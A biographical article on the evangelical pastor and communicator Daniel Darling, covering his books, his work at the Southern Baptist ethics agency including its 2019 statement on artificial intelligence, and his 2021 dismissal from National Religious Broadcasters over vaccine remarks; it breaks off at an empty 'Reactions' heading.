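# Daniel Darling: Pastor, Author and Southern Baptist Communicator

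## Pastor and writer in Illinois, to 2013

Daniel Darling is an American evangelical pastor and author. From about 2008 to 2013 he was senior pastor of Gages Lake Bible Church, a small congregation near Chicago. He then spent seven years as vice president for communications at the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the ethics and public policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC). In 2020 he became senior vice president for communications at National Religious Broadcasters (NRB), an association of Christian media organisations. Since November 2021 he has directed the Land Center for Cultural Engagement at Southwestern Baptist Theological Seminary in Fort Worth, Texas. He also teaches at Texas Baptist College, the seminary's undergraduate college. Its faculty page, *Daniel M. Darling*, lists 20 books that he has written, co-written or edited.

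### The institutions, and the image of God

Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion, the authority of the Bible and spreading the Christian message. The SBC is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. When Darling joined its ethics agency in 2013, the denomination had more than 15.8 million members in over 46,000 churches, according to an ERLC press release. Each church governs itself, hires its own pastor and decides how much to give to the Cooperative Program, a common fund that pays for seminaries, missionaries and agencies. Delegates from the churches meet annually and elect the trustees who oversee each institution. In September 2013, the ERLC's trustees elected three executives, including Darling, and approved a budget of $3.19 million, according to Baptist Press, the denomination's news service.

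In a Servants of Grace interview, *Seven Questions about Books, Life, and Ministry with Dan Darling*, Darling later said that the agency represents Southern Baptists in the public square and helps them think through moral questions. The trustees were more careful about the word "represents". At the same 2013 meeting, they endorsed a statement that the ERLC would continue not to claim to represent all Southern Baptists, and would communicate the views in the denomination's annual resolutions. The agency needs the goodwill of the churches it speaks for because they are free to withhold their money.

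NRB is not tied to one denomination. Its members, about 1,100 in 2021, are Christian radio and television stations and other media organisations. In *Why I Do This*, Burroughs (2011) called its convention the largest annual gathering of Christian media leaders. Darling first attended the convention while he was still a pastor.

Much of Darling's later writing draws on the evangelical teaching, taken from the Book of Genesis, that God made every human being in his own image. He and other evangelicals infer from it that people have equal dignity, whatever their age, race or ability. In passages from his 2018 book *The Dignity Revolution* that readers have posted on Goodreads' *Daniel Darling*, he defines racism as giving one group of "image-bearers" greater value than another. He adds that Christians who defend the unborn as image-bearers but keep quiet about race should expect people to accuse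 them of double standards.

### Training and the Gages Lake pastorate

Darling, a native of Arlington Heights, Illinois, grew up in a Baptist church in the Chicago suburbs. He earned a bachelor's degree in pastoral ministries from Dayspring Bible College in Mundelein, Illinois, in 2002 and also studied at Trinity Evangelical Divinity School, according to Point of View's guest biography, *Daniel Darling*.

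His first long job was on a church staff. In *Embracing My Less than Spectacular Church*, a Christianity Today essay of 9 September 2013, he recalled nearly nine years in a senior post at one of the largest evangelical churches in suburban Chicago. That would put the start of the job around 1999 or 2000, before he had his degree. According to a blog review of his book *REAL* (2012), he worked for most of his adult life at the church where he grew up, so the two descriptions probably concern the same church. He left unhappily. In Christianity Today's *The Church That Saved Me* (2014), he called the church of his childhood, which he did not name, an unhealthy environment and said its poor models of leadership had shaken him and his wife. He may have been referring partly to an experience he recalled in a later essay for the magazine *The Lookout*, in which the man who ordained him doubted his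 fitness to be a pastor because "leaders are not nice".

He was 29 when he took over at Gages Lake. He started in about 2008, judging by his own count of five years in the September 2013 essay. The end date is clearer, because ERLC trustees elected him on 11 September 2013 and, according to Gages Lake Bible Church's *Senior Pastor*, the congregation chose his successor that same month. The successor had first joined the staff as an assistant pastor.

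By Darling's account, the church was struggling to stay open when he arrived and was looking for someone to rescue it. He says his years there brought higher attendance, though he gives no figures, and a renewed sense of purpose. He first tried a soccer camp. The church had poor facilities but a large open field, and the camp needed money up front and the labour of almost the whole congregation. It worked, and they repeated it every year. Most of the 2014 essay is about what the members did for him. One elder corrected his leadership over many meetings, and the church paid for Darling to attend conferences and let him make mistakes. He wrote that he had arrived with theories about sin and grace, and that sitting with dying parishioners and people losing their homes had made his sermons less tidy.

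The 2013 essay, the sharper of the two, is about what Darling calls "ministry jealousy", a phrase he borrows from an older colleague. On his old commute to the large church, he used to pass small, run-down churches and wonder what they were for, and then he became the pastor of one. Every conference and every bestselling book on church growth left him discouraged, and his wife told him to stop going to the conferences. He allows that some of this discontent is healthy, since a pastor ought to want more for his church, but he thinks it also drives ministers to leave after a few hard years for somewhere more successful. He traces it to what he sees as a mistaken belief that God works mainly through large and efficient organisations, and he answers that belief with Gideon, Moses and other unlikely biblical leaders. His church had baptised eight people that year, a number he guessed some megachurches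 would reach through one small group in a weekend. He had a national job two days after the essay appeared.

Darling had already taken up this theme three years into the pastorate, in a guest post for the blog of Ron Edmondson, who writes on church leadership. He admitted that the big names of the leadership industry intimidated him. He advised other small churches to do a few things well, stop apologising for the programmes they lacked, and treat volunteers like paid staff.

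### The first four books

Darling published five books before he left Illinois. The first two are devotionals for teenagers, meant for a few minutes of reading a day. *Teen People of the Bible* profiles young biblical figures as flawed people. The reviewer GeniusJen mentions its portrayals of Moses as arrogant but well-meaning and of Jeremiah as sometimes annoyed about serving God. *Crash Course* is more systematic. According to Ministry-to-Children's review, it runs for 100 days, with 20 ideas under each of five headings: doctrine, decisions, direction, devotion and delight. Each day has a short essay, a one-line summary, an exercise, a prayer and a Bible passage, and the topics include divorce and suffering.

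*iFaith: Connecting with God in the 21st Century* came out in January 2011. It opens in late 2008 with Barack Obama, about to become president, wondering whether he must give up his BlackBerry. In the published excerpt, *God, Google, and Grace*, Darling counts himself a member of the "Instant Generation" and tells readers he does not intend to trash technology or send anyone to a monastery. He grants that people may communicate more than earlier generations did, but he worries about the habit of expecting instant replies. People who wrote letters, he argues, chose their words with care because they had few chances to reach each other. Those who expect instant replies become impatient with machines, then demanding with other people, and finally restless with God. He uses himself as an example, annoyed that a frozen lunch takes two minutes in the microwave. He writes that prayer comes to work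 like "cosmic Gmail," with the believer firing off messages and listening for the ding.

Darling's remedy comes from the Bible. In *Connecting with God in the 21st Century*, an interview with the blogger Trevin Wax, he pointed out that David waited years between his anointing and his throne, and that Moses spent forty years in the desert before he led anyone. He called waiting the "DNA" of faith, the means by which God deepens trust. Much of the rest of the book explains familiar doctrines in the language of devices. Where Jesus compared himself to a vine and his followers to its branches, Darling tells readers to stay "plugged in". He complains that many Christians treat church as a petrol station, filling up on Sunday and running dry by Tuesday. He describes sin as a Trojan horse that breaks the connection, and confession as the way to restore it. He describes Psalm 73, a bitter complaint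 to God, as a prayer in capital letters, and approves of it because he thinks God prefers an angry prayer to silence.

Reviewers liked the book but disagreed about its subject. The Publishers Weekly review, *iFaith*, described it as a book about how technology affects relationships and highlighted its warning to young people against using devices to shut out the risks of real life. A Patheos reviewer, in *iFaith* (2015), considered it a study of scripture that used technology to start the conversation. In *Review of iFaith by Daniel Darling* (2011), a blogger noted that it hardly examines how a digital age affects the soul and wished that it cited its sources. The Toronto pastor Darryl Dash, in *iFaith* (2011), praised it for saying almost nothing new.

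The Patheos reading seems right. Darling does ask how hurry has affected prayer, but his answer draws on introspection and Bible stories, without research into how people use their phones. If God had to teach Moses and David to wait, impatience predates smartphones, and the book can show at most that devices make it worse.

*Real: Owning Your Christian Faith* (2012) has a tighter argument. It concerns people who, like Darling, grew up in church, whom he calls second-generation Christians. Evangelicals were then worrying over surveys of young people leaving, and Darling observed in *Prone to Wander* that the proposed cures conflicted. Some critics blamed too much politics and others too little, and people cited the same figures for and against youth groups. Darling's explanation is original sin, the doctrine that everyone inherits an inclination to do wrong. He told Wax, in *2nd Generation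 Christians*, that parents and churches behave as if the right system would produce perfect children, then punish themselves with guilt when it fails. In *Owning Your Christian Faith*, an interview with the Christian Broadcasting Network, he remembered sitting through appeals for conversion as a boy and assuming they were for somebody else.

Original sin can explain why some children of every generation leave, but not why more would leave now than before, since by definition it does not change. This was not a problem for Darling, who doubted that an unusual number were leaving. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer of *Real* found him persuasive on the need for a faith of one's own, but objected that he stretched "second-generation" to cover the children of all believers, and that this book too had no notes or bibliography.

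### Activist Faith

Darling's fifth book, *Activist Faith*, published in July 2013, moved from private devotion to public questions. He wrote it with Dillon Burroughs, an author and speaker, and Dan King, a blogger. In BibleDude's *my activist faith*, King traced his own interest to a group of eighth-graders who could list things Christians do not do, such as swearing and drinking, but had no answer when he asked what Christians do.

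The book takes up twelve disputed issues. Darling (2013), in *Activist Faith Releases Next Week*, explained that it gives Christians reasons to care about each one and suggests what individuals and churches can do "locally and outside of politics". Darling, Burroughs and King wrote equal numbers of chapters. According to the contents list in BibleDude's *Activist Faith*, Darling wrote the four on immigration, on protecting life "from start to finish", on family and sexuality, and on crime and prisons. Burroughs's subjects included human trafficking and the environment, and King's included poverty and orphans. In its description, the publisher tells Democrats, Republicans and independents alike that God asks for more than a vote or a tweet: feeding the hungry, visiting prisoners and caring for orphans.

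This approach has an obvious limit, which is evident in Darling's own chapters. Governments decide who may stay in the country and who goes to prison. A church can help an immigrant family or visit an inmate without politics, but it cannot change the law that way. Darling saw at least part of the difficulty. He denied that the authors wanted Christians to retreat from the public square, and said only that there were good ways to solve problems without campaigns and picket signs. Earlier in the year he had interviewed Samuel Rodriguez, a Hispanic evangelical leader who also endorsed the book, on why evangelicals should care about immigration reform, which is a matter of legislation.

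### Columns and a second career

Darling wrote constantly for websites and magazines alongside his books. By January 2011 he was a columnist for Crosswalk, a Christian website, and he wrote a column called The Friday Five for the religion site Patheos. He also published interviews under that name in *Leadership Journal*, Christianity Today's magazine for pastors. Christianity Today's *Daniel Darling* lists more than twenty of these interviews from before he left for the ERLC, including some with people outside his own camp. He asked the blogger Rachel Held Evans whether Christians who disagree about the roles of men and women can get along, and he asked Michael Wear what evangelicals misunderstood about President Obama.

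His writing about social media dealt mostly with manners and temptation. Covenant Eyes, a company that sells software for monitoring one's own internet use, collects his posts as *Articles by Daniel Darling*. In them he more than once calls social networks "wonderful" tools for friendship and ministry, then lists the dangers. The first of his "10 Things You Should Never Do Online" is airing private grievances, which he thinks people should settle in person. Another post, on Facebook addiction, leaves prevention largely to parents. As in *iFaith*, he treats the technology as given and puts the responsibility on the user, and he says little in these posts about how companies design their products. One post, on the lamest excuse for not using internet accountability, also makes the case for the software Covenant Eyes was selling.

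His writing gave him a readership far larger than his congregation. In September 2013, Biblical Recorder's *ERLC adds 5 new staff members* introduced him to Southern Baptists, listing four magazines, five books and a popular blog. Earlier that year, Darling had interviewed Russell Moore, the newly elected president of the ERLC, for Friday Five and asked him whether conservative evangelicals were rethinking their political engagement. Within months, Moore hired him as a pastor who understood both "the old-time religion and the new media landscape".

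## Communications chief at the Southern Baptist ethics agency, 2013 to 2020

Russell Moore took over the ERLC on 1 June 2013 from Richard Land, who had led it for 25 years. Moore brought two senior aides from Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, Kentucky, and they started work that month, before the trustees confirmed them. The trustees approved both men and Darling on 11 September, the day after Moore's inauguration in Washington. Darling would work from the Nashville office. Moore also hired Trillia Newbell, a freelance journalist, as consultant for women's initiatives.

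In a February 2020 letter to his trustees, Moore recalled "constant pressure" from another SBC leader over the hiring of Darling and Newbell. The letter leaked in 2021, and Miller (2021) reprinted the passage in *The Racially Insensitive Comments about Trillia Newbell were Made by…*. According to the letter, the leader said he objected because neither of them had an adequate Southern Baptist background. When Moore answered him in person, the leader said he had really been worried about "that black girl" and whether she was an egalitarian, someone who believes women may hold the same church offices as men.

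Moore did not name him. Phillip Bethancourt, one of the aides Moore had brought from Louisville, identified him as Paige Patterson in Religion News Service's *SBC sources*, and a second Southern Baptist source agreed. Patterson, then president of Southwestern Seminary, had helped lead the conservative takeover of the denomination in the 1980s and 1990s. Patterson denied making the comments and said he had never heard of Newbell. Bethancourt's account is second-hand. He and other staff heard about the conversation from Moore's side, though he said this was right after it happened.

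If Moore remembered correctly, the complaint about backgrounds was a pretext, at least in Newbell's case, but it had some basis in Darling's. In its announcement, the ERLC described the new chief of staff as a lifelong Southern Baptist but recommended Darling for his books, articles and time as a pastor. Darling acquired the denominational ties afterwards. From 2015 he worked part-time as a pastor at Green Hill Church in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee, which Baptist News Global describes as a Southern Baptist congregation in suburban Nashville. He oversaw teaching and discipleship and did some of the preaching. In 2017 he completed a master's degree at Southern Seminary, the school Moore's aides had come from.

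### From radio to podcasts

According to Christianity Today's *ERLC Shifts Staff as Three Longtime Leaders Move On* (2020), Darling oversaw the agency's shift away from a print magazine and a radio programme, which had anchored its communications. By 2020 the ERLC had podcasts, a redesigned website, a remade magazine and nearly 40,000 Twitter followers. But Darling deserves only part of the credit for the change, because the agency had made the biggest cuts before he arrived. The radio programme, *For Faith & Family*, had taken more than a tenth of the budget and last aired in July 2013. Baptist Press reported that the new budget had nothing for airtime and almost nothing for print. The new website also went live the day before the trustees elected him.

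Moore argued for digital media on the grounds that the staff could see who was using their material and for what. He also wanted material that very different churches could use. In June 2013, when the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law defining marriage as the union of a man and a woman, the agency had a two-sided document ready. Some churches put it in the Sunday bulletin, some posted it online, and others texted it.

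Darling took charge of this system and built on it. The magazine returned under its original name, *Light*, after a break that the Southern Baptist Historical Library and Archives dates to 2013 and 2014. He hosted a podcast, *The Way Home*, and wrote for *The Washington Post* and *The Huffington Post*, where few readers would have been Southern Baptists. Forty thousand followers is not many for a denomination of about 15 million people, although the count doesn't show how many pastors used the articles.

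### Speaking for a divided denomination

Land had reliably supported Republican politicians, but Moore and his staff criticised both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential campaign. That May, after Moore criticised him on television, Trump called Moore a "nasty guy with no heart" on Twitter, as Allen (2016) reported in *Trump lashes out at SBC spokesman*. The dispute within the denomination continued after the election. Christianity Today's *Trump Adviser's Megachurch Withholds Major Donation from SBC* (2017) reported that Prestonwood Baptist Church in Texas had put its gifts to the Cooperative Program, about $1 million a year, into escrow over the ERLC's positions. A month later, the leaders of Moore's board defended him, and Moore apologised for the second time for his part in the division.

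Few churches followed Prestonwood in withholding money. Christianity Today reported that an SBC committee put the share at less than .0016 percent. That would be less than one church out of some 46,000, so the figure is probably a proportion mislabelled as a percentage, which would make it about 70 churches. Either way the financial damage was small, but the distrust remained. In February 2020 the SBC's Executive Committee, which runs the denomination's business between annual meetings, appointed another task force to study the agency. Moore thought it lazy to blame all this on Trump. According to The Week, he wrote that month that SBC leaders were hounding him for criticizing how they had handled sexual abuse.

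Darling's job was harder than an ordinary spokesman's because some of the people he had to reach thought the agency's president had insulted them, and because the agency had promised not to claim to speak for every Southern Baptist.

### The Dignity Revolution

Darling kept writing books. *The Original Jesus* (2015) is about the versions of Jesus that people invent to suit themselves. The more ambitious *The Dignity Revolution* (2018) addresses readers who don't fit in either political party, or who suspect that their party has come to shape their convictions more than the Bible has.

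Darling begins with *Horton Hears a Who*, the children's book by Theodor Geisel, better known as Dr. Seuss. Geisel had drawn wartime cartoons that presented Japanese people as less than human. He toured Japan in 1953, met survivors of the atomic bombs and wrote the book after returning home. Its refrain is that a person's a person, no matter how small. Darling reads the book as an apology. He doubts that Geisel was a believer, but thinks he had borrowed a Christian idea.

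Darling's argument starts from Genesis. In a November 2018 interview for Think Biblically, a podcast from Biola University in California, he pointed out that God speaks most of creation into existence but forms human beings by hand, in his own image. Darling concludes that people are neither gods nor animals, and that their worth is a gift they don't earn by being useful or clever and can't lose through illness, crime or bad choices. He blames people's mistreatment of each other on sin, which distorts the image and leads them to justify harming those they have pushed to the margins. He believes that Christ, the perfect image of God, can restore what sin has damaged, and that those Christ restores owe their neighbours practical care as well as preaching. In the book's introduction, Darling calls personal salvation without love of neighbour "an incomplete gospel", and he considers social justice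 powerless unless individuals change too.

Darling does not think dignity has a secure foundation without God. He told the podcast that the drafters of the United Nations' declaration of human rights agreed on the text but could not agree on a moral basis for it. His hosts raised the objections of two secular critics. The philosopher Peter Singer regards a special status for humans as prejudice in favour of one's own species, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has attacked the whole concept of dignity. Darling replied that Singer was at least following secularism to its conclusion. He added that both men show that they believe humans are special whenever they argue, because they address people rather than vegetable gardens or sea mammals.

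That last reply does not work. Singer can agree that only people follow arguments, since he ties moral status to mental capacities. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia cannot follow an argument either, and they are the people whose equal worth Darling wants to protect. His case is stronger when he keeps to theology, though it will then persuade only people who share his theology.

Nine of the twelve chapters apply the premise to public questions: race, abortion, prisons and immigration, death and health care, work and poverty, sexuality and marriage, technology, religious liberty, and party politics. As a white evangelical, Darling found the chapter on race the hardest to write, and he talked to friends before writing it. He returns to the striking sanitation workers of Memphis, whose signs read "I am a man". He firmly opposes abortion, but asks readers to consider how economic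 structures and health policy can leave poor women feeling they have no other option. He favours criminal justice that repairs the harm done by crime, but still holds that offenders deserve punishment.

Reviewers admired the book's range but wanted more depth. Jeffrey Brauch, a law professor who reviewed it for Christianity Today, noted that a single chapter covers sentencing, gun rights, prison conditions, the death penalty, immigration and human trafficking. *Human Dignity Is Not a Political Platform*, a review in The Gospel Coalition, praised Darling's non-partisan vision but asked whether it was realistic in a rigid two-party system.

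Jake Meador, the editor of Mere Orthodoxy, was more critical. He thought evangelicals in the Trump years badly needed the reminder that God loves their neighbours. But he complained that on immigration, health care and politics, Darling keeps concluding that good Christians can disagree about what respect for dignity requires. Meador thought older Christian writers would have helped Darling say what people owe each other. He found the chapter on religious liberty the most interesting because Darling names the policies he wants there.

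Meador is right, and the difficulty lies in the premise that everyone has equal worth. It gives Christians a reason to care whether a poor patient can see a doctor. But whether markets or governments do more for that patient depends on how insurers, hospitals and officials behave, which nobody can learn from Genesis. Darling more or less concedes this. He told the podcast that he leans towards markets, but he admits that in a market a person with cancer may be considered not worth the risk. The same problem arises with immigration. He has good grounds for objecting when conservative Christians call immigrants "rats" or "invaders", and he accepts that governments must control their borders, but equal worth does not determine how many visas to issue. He also denies that one group's flourishing can be an obstacle to another's. That is partly a claim about economics, and it may be false in particular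 places, since two families of equal worth can still compete for one flat.

When Darling reaches a definite policy, he adds something to the premise that people bear God's image. His position on abortion depends on the claim that the unborn are already human beings, for which he cites Psalm 139. On religious liberty, he sides with the baker in the Masterpiece Cakeshop case, who refused to make a cake for a gay couple's wedding. The baker and the couple all bear God's image, so the premise alone does not settle the case. Darling also relies on the claim that respecting people does not mean affirming their choices. One could accept that claim and still think a shop open to the public must serve everyone.

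Darling could fairly answer that he was not writing a party platform. He says he wrote for "pastors and plumbers", and near the end he argues that for every argument made online or in a politician's office, hundreds of daily encounters test a Christian's belief in dignity. The book is more useful as a guide to conduct than to legislation.

Moyle (2018), in *Seeing the image of God in other people*, summed up the technology chapter, "I Am Not My Avatar", as a call for thoughtful and intentional use, which is close to what Darling had said in *iFaith*. Darling went further in the podcast interview. He said that inventing things is one way people reflect a God who creates, but that Christians should ask what technology is doing to them as well as what they are doing with it. He credited social media with giving a voice to people whom others had ignored, and blamed it for displacing the face-to-face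 company that people need. This time he cited research on screens and the social skills of the young, from the psychologist Jean Twenge's book *iGen*. He suggested that a church service, with its shared bread and cup, might give digitally exhausted people some rest.

He briefly mentioned AI in the same answer. He said there was "a big discussion" about it and asked how it was displacing work and affecting people's humanity, but he did not try to answer either question.

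### The 2019 statement on artificial intelligence

Darling's colleagues attempted an answer less than five months later, on 11 April 2019, when the ERLC released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* at an event in Washington. It has a preamble and twelve articles, on the image of God, AI as technology, AI's relationship to humanity, medicine, bias, sexuality, work, data and privacy, security, war, public policy, and the future of AI. In each article the signers affirm some claims and deny others, with Bible references.

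The signers are hopeful about much of AI. They regard it as a product of human creativity, count medical advances as gifts of God, and accept that AI may inform moral decisions and has legitimate uses in policing and intelligence. Their denials mostly concern responsibility. They hold that people cannot hand their moral accountability to a machine, in war or anywhere else, because only humanity will answer to God for what its tools do. They deny both that the use of AI is morally neutral and that a machine is a moral agent. These denials are consistent if the people who build and use AI always bear the blame.

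In the more specific articles, the signers condemn the use of AI for sexual pleasure and hold that informed consent does not always make collecting personal data ethical. On work, they deny that a person's worth depends only on economic contribution. According to Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they also oppose using AI to move towards lives of pure leisure, even if society becomes rich enough to allow it.

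In the last article they deny that AI will ever have the same worth as a human being. The reasoning, as in Darling's book, is that worth is God's gift to human beings and does not depend on ability, so no improvement in a machine's abilities could give it that worth. Someone who ties moral status to self-awareness or the capacity to suffer, as Singer does, would have to leave the question open.

In Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, called the AI statement "a pioneering move" but found it weaker on the practical issues that cutting-edge technology raises. Tripp Parker, an Amazon manager who had reviewed a draft and signed the statement, thought it "anemic" about the effect of sin on the people developing AI. He also wanted a more positive account of what AI could do for society.

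Jason Thacker, the ERLC's creative director, led the project and developed the text with outside experts in theology, technology, law and medicine. The text had between 60 and 70 initial signers. *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019) lists Moore, Thacker, SBC president J. D. Greear, Newbell and Richard Land among them. The ERLC's own explainer also lists theologians such as Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw.

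Strode, the ERLC and Christianity Today do not name Darling among the signers of the AI statement. Each named only some of them, however, and Christianity Today also mentioned unnamed "leaders" of the agency, so he may have signed. He did sign an earlier declaration on marriage, which Christianity Today's *Here We Stand* (2015) printed with his name and ERLC title. As head of communications he may well have helped to publicise the AI statement, but no account of its drafting or launch describes him as having a part in it. Thacker later published a book, *The Age of AI*, and in April 2020 Moore made him the agency's chair of research in technology ethics.

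By then, members of Moore's first team were leaving. Andrew Walker, the former director of research, had left in October 2019 to teach at Southern Seminary, and Bethancourt accepted a pastorate in Texas on 26 April 2020. The ERLC said the departures had nothing to do with the new task force, whose appointment the ERLC's trustees had called "unwarranted, divisive, and disrespectful". According to the Biblical Recorder, Darling announced on 22 April 2020 that he was leaving to run communications for NRB. The move was a promotion of sorts, to senior vice president.

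## National Religious Broadcasters and the vaccine dispute, 2020 to 2021

Troy Miller, the chief executive of NRB, recruited Darling from the ERLC to be NRB's spokesman during a period of upheaval. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the board chair, Janet Parshall, resigned unexpectedly on 29 April 2020, a week after Darling announced his move, and that her husband resigned as general counsel at the same time. Religion News Service (2021) found in NRB's tax filings that the association had run a series of large deficits between 2012 and 2018 and had only recently returned to surplus.

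NRB exists partly to defend its members' freedom of speech, but its own officers had to be careful about what they said. In January 2002 its new president, Wayne Pederson, told a Minneapolis newspaper that NRB should emphasise gospel ministry and that "we get associated with the far Christian right and marginalized". Several prominent broadcasters feared that he would pull the association back from conservative politics. Christianity Today's *Broadcast Bloodletting* recounted that the board had planned to install Pederson at its February convention but accepted his resignation instead.

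### A Way with Words

Darling's book *A Way with Words: Using Our Online Conversations for Good* came out in 2020, his first year in the job. He wrote it for Christians who had joined in the hostility on social media and for those so tired of it that they wanted to leave, and he advises against both responses. In an interview about the book, he said social media was now so much a part of American life that Christians had no real choice but to engage, though they could choose their stands more carefully. He had made similar pleas since his years as a pastor in Illinois, when he wrote about political rumours involving George Soros and the Koch brothers, wealthy donors to the left and the right.

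As in *iFaith*, the remedy is mostly self-restraint. That is sensible advice for one person, but it does little about the rewards for behaving badly, which Darling came to emphasise more. In September 2021 he told Emma Green of *The Atlantic* that people had "perverse incentives" to demonise opponents and spread conspiracy theories, because that is how they build an audience. If he is right, careful writers will often have fewer readers than reckless ones, and their courtesy will not stop rumours from spreading.

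### The column and the broadcast

In the summer of 2021, the Delta variant was causing a new surge of COVID-19 infections in the United States, and many white evangelicals were still unvaccinated. In a June survey by the Public Religion Research Institute, about a quarter of white evangelicals said they would refuse a vaccine and another fifth were hesitant, though hesitancy had fallen in many religious groups since March.

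Darling addressed the doubters in a *USA Today* column published on Sunday 1 August. (The Washington Times dates it to 2 August, possibly from the print edition.) He began by agreeing with them on many points. In the long extracts in GetReligion's *Thinking about the practical impact of shaming messages aimed at vaccine-resistant believers*, he complained that officials had promised two weeks of shutdowns that went on for months, and that they had condemned public gatherings and then praised protests. He accused journalists of shaming some groups for gathering while ignoring others. He thought questions about a new vaccine were reasonable and said nobody should shame people into getting vaccinated.

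He and his family had got vaccinated anyway. He had followed the vaccine's development since early 2020 and considered it one of the most amazing discoveries in modern history. He also pointed out that many of the scientists and doctors behind it were devout Christians, and said his family had lost an uncle, a church member and their piano teacher to COVID. The scientists' faith is not evidence that a vaccine works, though it might reassure a suspicious reader about their motives. On television he cited the vaccine's rigorous testing, which is a better reason to trust it.

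That appearance, on MSNBC's *Morning Joe*, took place on Wednesday 18 August. Religion News Service, which broke the story of Darling's dismissal, dated the appearance to 2 August, and some later accounts may have copied the mistake. National Review's *Here’s What Got Evangelical Pastor Dan Darling Fired* has a full transcript of the episode, which it dates to 18 August, and the transcript includes the remarks that Religion News Service quoted about trust, conspiracies and talking to a doctor. It doesn't include the passage about the piano teacher, which Religion News Service also attributed to the broadcast. That passage comes from the column, so Religion News Service may have mixed up the dates of the two as well. TheWrap's *‘Morning Joe’ Rips Firing of Christian Broadcasters’ Spokesman for Pro-Vax Show Appearance* also reports that the hosts reviewed an interview from 18 August when they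 returned to the subject on 30 August.

The host, Joe Scarborough, asked how faith had influenced Darling's decision. Darling answered that Christians must love their neighbours, and that people who get vaccinated protect themselves and help keep the virus from spreading to others. As in *The Dignity Revolution*, his argument depends on a fact as well as a biblical premise. If the vaccine protected only the person who received it, love of neighbour would be a much weaker reason to get vaccinated.

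Darling thought doctors, pharmacists and pastors would persuade people better than "elites" could. He would start with people's real fears, concede that officials had been inconsistent, and then explain how scientists had tested the vaccine. He would also tell conservatives that Donald Trump, who was not someone to follow conventional wisdom, had championed the vaccine and taken it himself.

Scarborough also asked about people who gloated online when someone unvaccinated fell ill. Darling said such a patient was a human being made in the image of God and more than the sum of his or her opinions. He pointed out that nobody withholds treatment from smokers who get cancer. His answer rests on the premise of *The Dignity Revolution*, which is most useful here because it doesn't depend on epidemiology. It implies that people who refuse a vaccine still have a claim to care.

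Darling's defence of evangelicals as a group was weaker. On the programme he cited the researcher Ryan Burge to say that they were not the most hesitant Americans, which could be true even if they were more hesitant than average. Two weeks later he told Green that the idea of evangelicals as disproportionately hesitant "isn't really true". The polls suggest that it was true of white evangelicals. An NBC News poll, reported in The Christian Post's *NRB fires spokesman Dan Darling for violating vaccine-neutral policy*, found that 59% of them had been vaccinated. That was a majority, as Darling said, but it was below the 69% for all adults.

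### The neutrality directive

The date of the broadcast shows when Miller told his staff to stay neutral. NRB wrote in its dismissal letter that Darling had advocated vaccination "in direct violation of the instructions given 10 days earlier", according to the part of the letter that The Washington Times obtained. Ten days before the broadcast was 8 August, a week after the column. If the broadcast had been on 2 August, the instructions would have come before the column as well.

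Miller's wording supports this. According to Christianity Today's *Daniel Darling Fired from NRB After Pro-Vaccine Remarks*, he said he had told staff that vaccines were not something NRB was called to advocate for "one way or another", and that "from here out NRB stays neutral". So the directive did not cover the column, and NRB apparently did not object to it when it was published. Miller said he issued the directive after questions arose about where NRB stood. The column may well have prompted those questions, though only the timing suggests it.

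It is harder to establish how clearly Darling heard the instruction. In *The Evangelical Who Got Fired for Promoting Vaccines* (Green, 2021), he recalled some informal conversations with a few staff members about neutrality being NRB's official position, but said nobody had told him not to talk to the media. A source told Christianity Today that NRB had not previously asked him to seek approval for interviews. Both claims may be true, but they don't clear him, because Miller could forbid his staff to advocate for vaccines without forbidding interviews.

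Darling also argued that he had stayed neutral. In Gray News' *Evangelical pastor loses job with religious broadcasting group after taking stance* (2021), he said he had only described his own experience and encouraged people to talk to their doctors. He did both on *Morning Joe*, but he also told viewers they could be confident that the vaccine worked and explained how to win over Trump voters. He seems to have understood neutrality as a matter of tone, telling Green that it meant respecting people's fears and letting them decide with a doctor "rather than browbeating them". He met that standard, but Miller evidently meant that NRB should not promote vaccines at all, a rule that Darling, as its senior vice president, had broken on national television.

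### Two accounts of a dismissal

In the last week of August, NRB's leaders told Darling that he had violated the association's neutrality. A source authorised to speak for him told Religion News Service that he could either sign a statement admitting insubordination or lose his job. He refused to sign on Wednesday 25 August, according to TheWrap. NRB dismissed him on Friday 27 August, without severance pay, the source said. Darling said in a statement that he was "sad and disappointed" and grieved that the issues dividing the country were dividing Christians too.

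Miller at first confirmed only that Darling had left, and called him "a great friend". The next day he wrote on Twitter that NRB had never dismissed anyone for their views on vaccines and had never asked Darling to recant. He said NRB had offered Darling "a path to another position" with full benefits and a significant salary, but Darling chose "to depart". Miller added that neutrality was his own directive and not NRB policy, because only the board or its executive committee could make policy.

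The two sides agreed more about the other job offered to Darling than their public statements suggested. Darling's side did not deny the offer. A source told The Washington Times that the job was at NRB TV, a sister ministry, that it paid nearly $50,000 a year less, and that Darling could have it only if he signed the admission. When the newspaper put those terms to Miller on 30 August, he did not dispute them. He said that Darling "was going to a lower position" and that he was removed from the senior one because of "an issue of subordination."

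Miller was right that nobody had asked Darling to recant, according to the later account from Darling's own source. Religion News Service first reported a demand to recant, but corrected the story after the source explained that the document concerned insubordination. Darling could presumably have signed it and still believed in the vaccine, but he would have had to agree that he had defied his employer by expressing that belief.

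But NRB's own documents contradict Miller's claim that Darling chose to leave. Religion News Service confirmed that NRB cited the *Morning Joe* appearance in its letter and said it was terminating Darling for "willful insubordination". On 3 September the executive committee announced in *NRB Executive Committee investigates a recent staff dismissal* that, after a review, it had unanimously affirmed Miller's actions "in the termination of" an employee it did not name. Darling did have a choice between demotion and dismissal, but according to his source, accepting the demotion also required a confession.

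The committee also called the media's account of the affair "inaccurate, incomplete, and almost incomprehensible", but it did not identify any errors. It said NRB had no position on vaccination because the subject lay outside its work, but remained concerned about how COVID-19 mandates affected religious liberty.

The committee's further claim that NRB had "not weighed in" on people's personal choices about vaccines is hard to reconcile with Miller's emails. In December 2020, he cited the coming vaccines when he moved the annual convention to June 2021. On 13 April he told supporters that the vaccines had "proven to be stunningly effective", and in May he was "excited" to announce that vaccinated guests would not need masks. None of this breaks a directive that Miller issued in August, and praising a vaccine is not the same as telling people to get it. Still, Darling had reason to think that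 praising vaccines was acceptable at NRB, since its chief executive had done so while promoting its main event.

### Reactions

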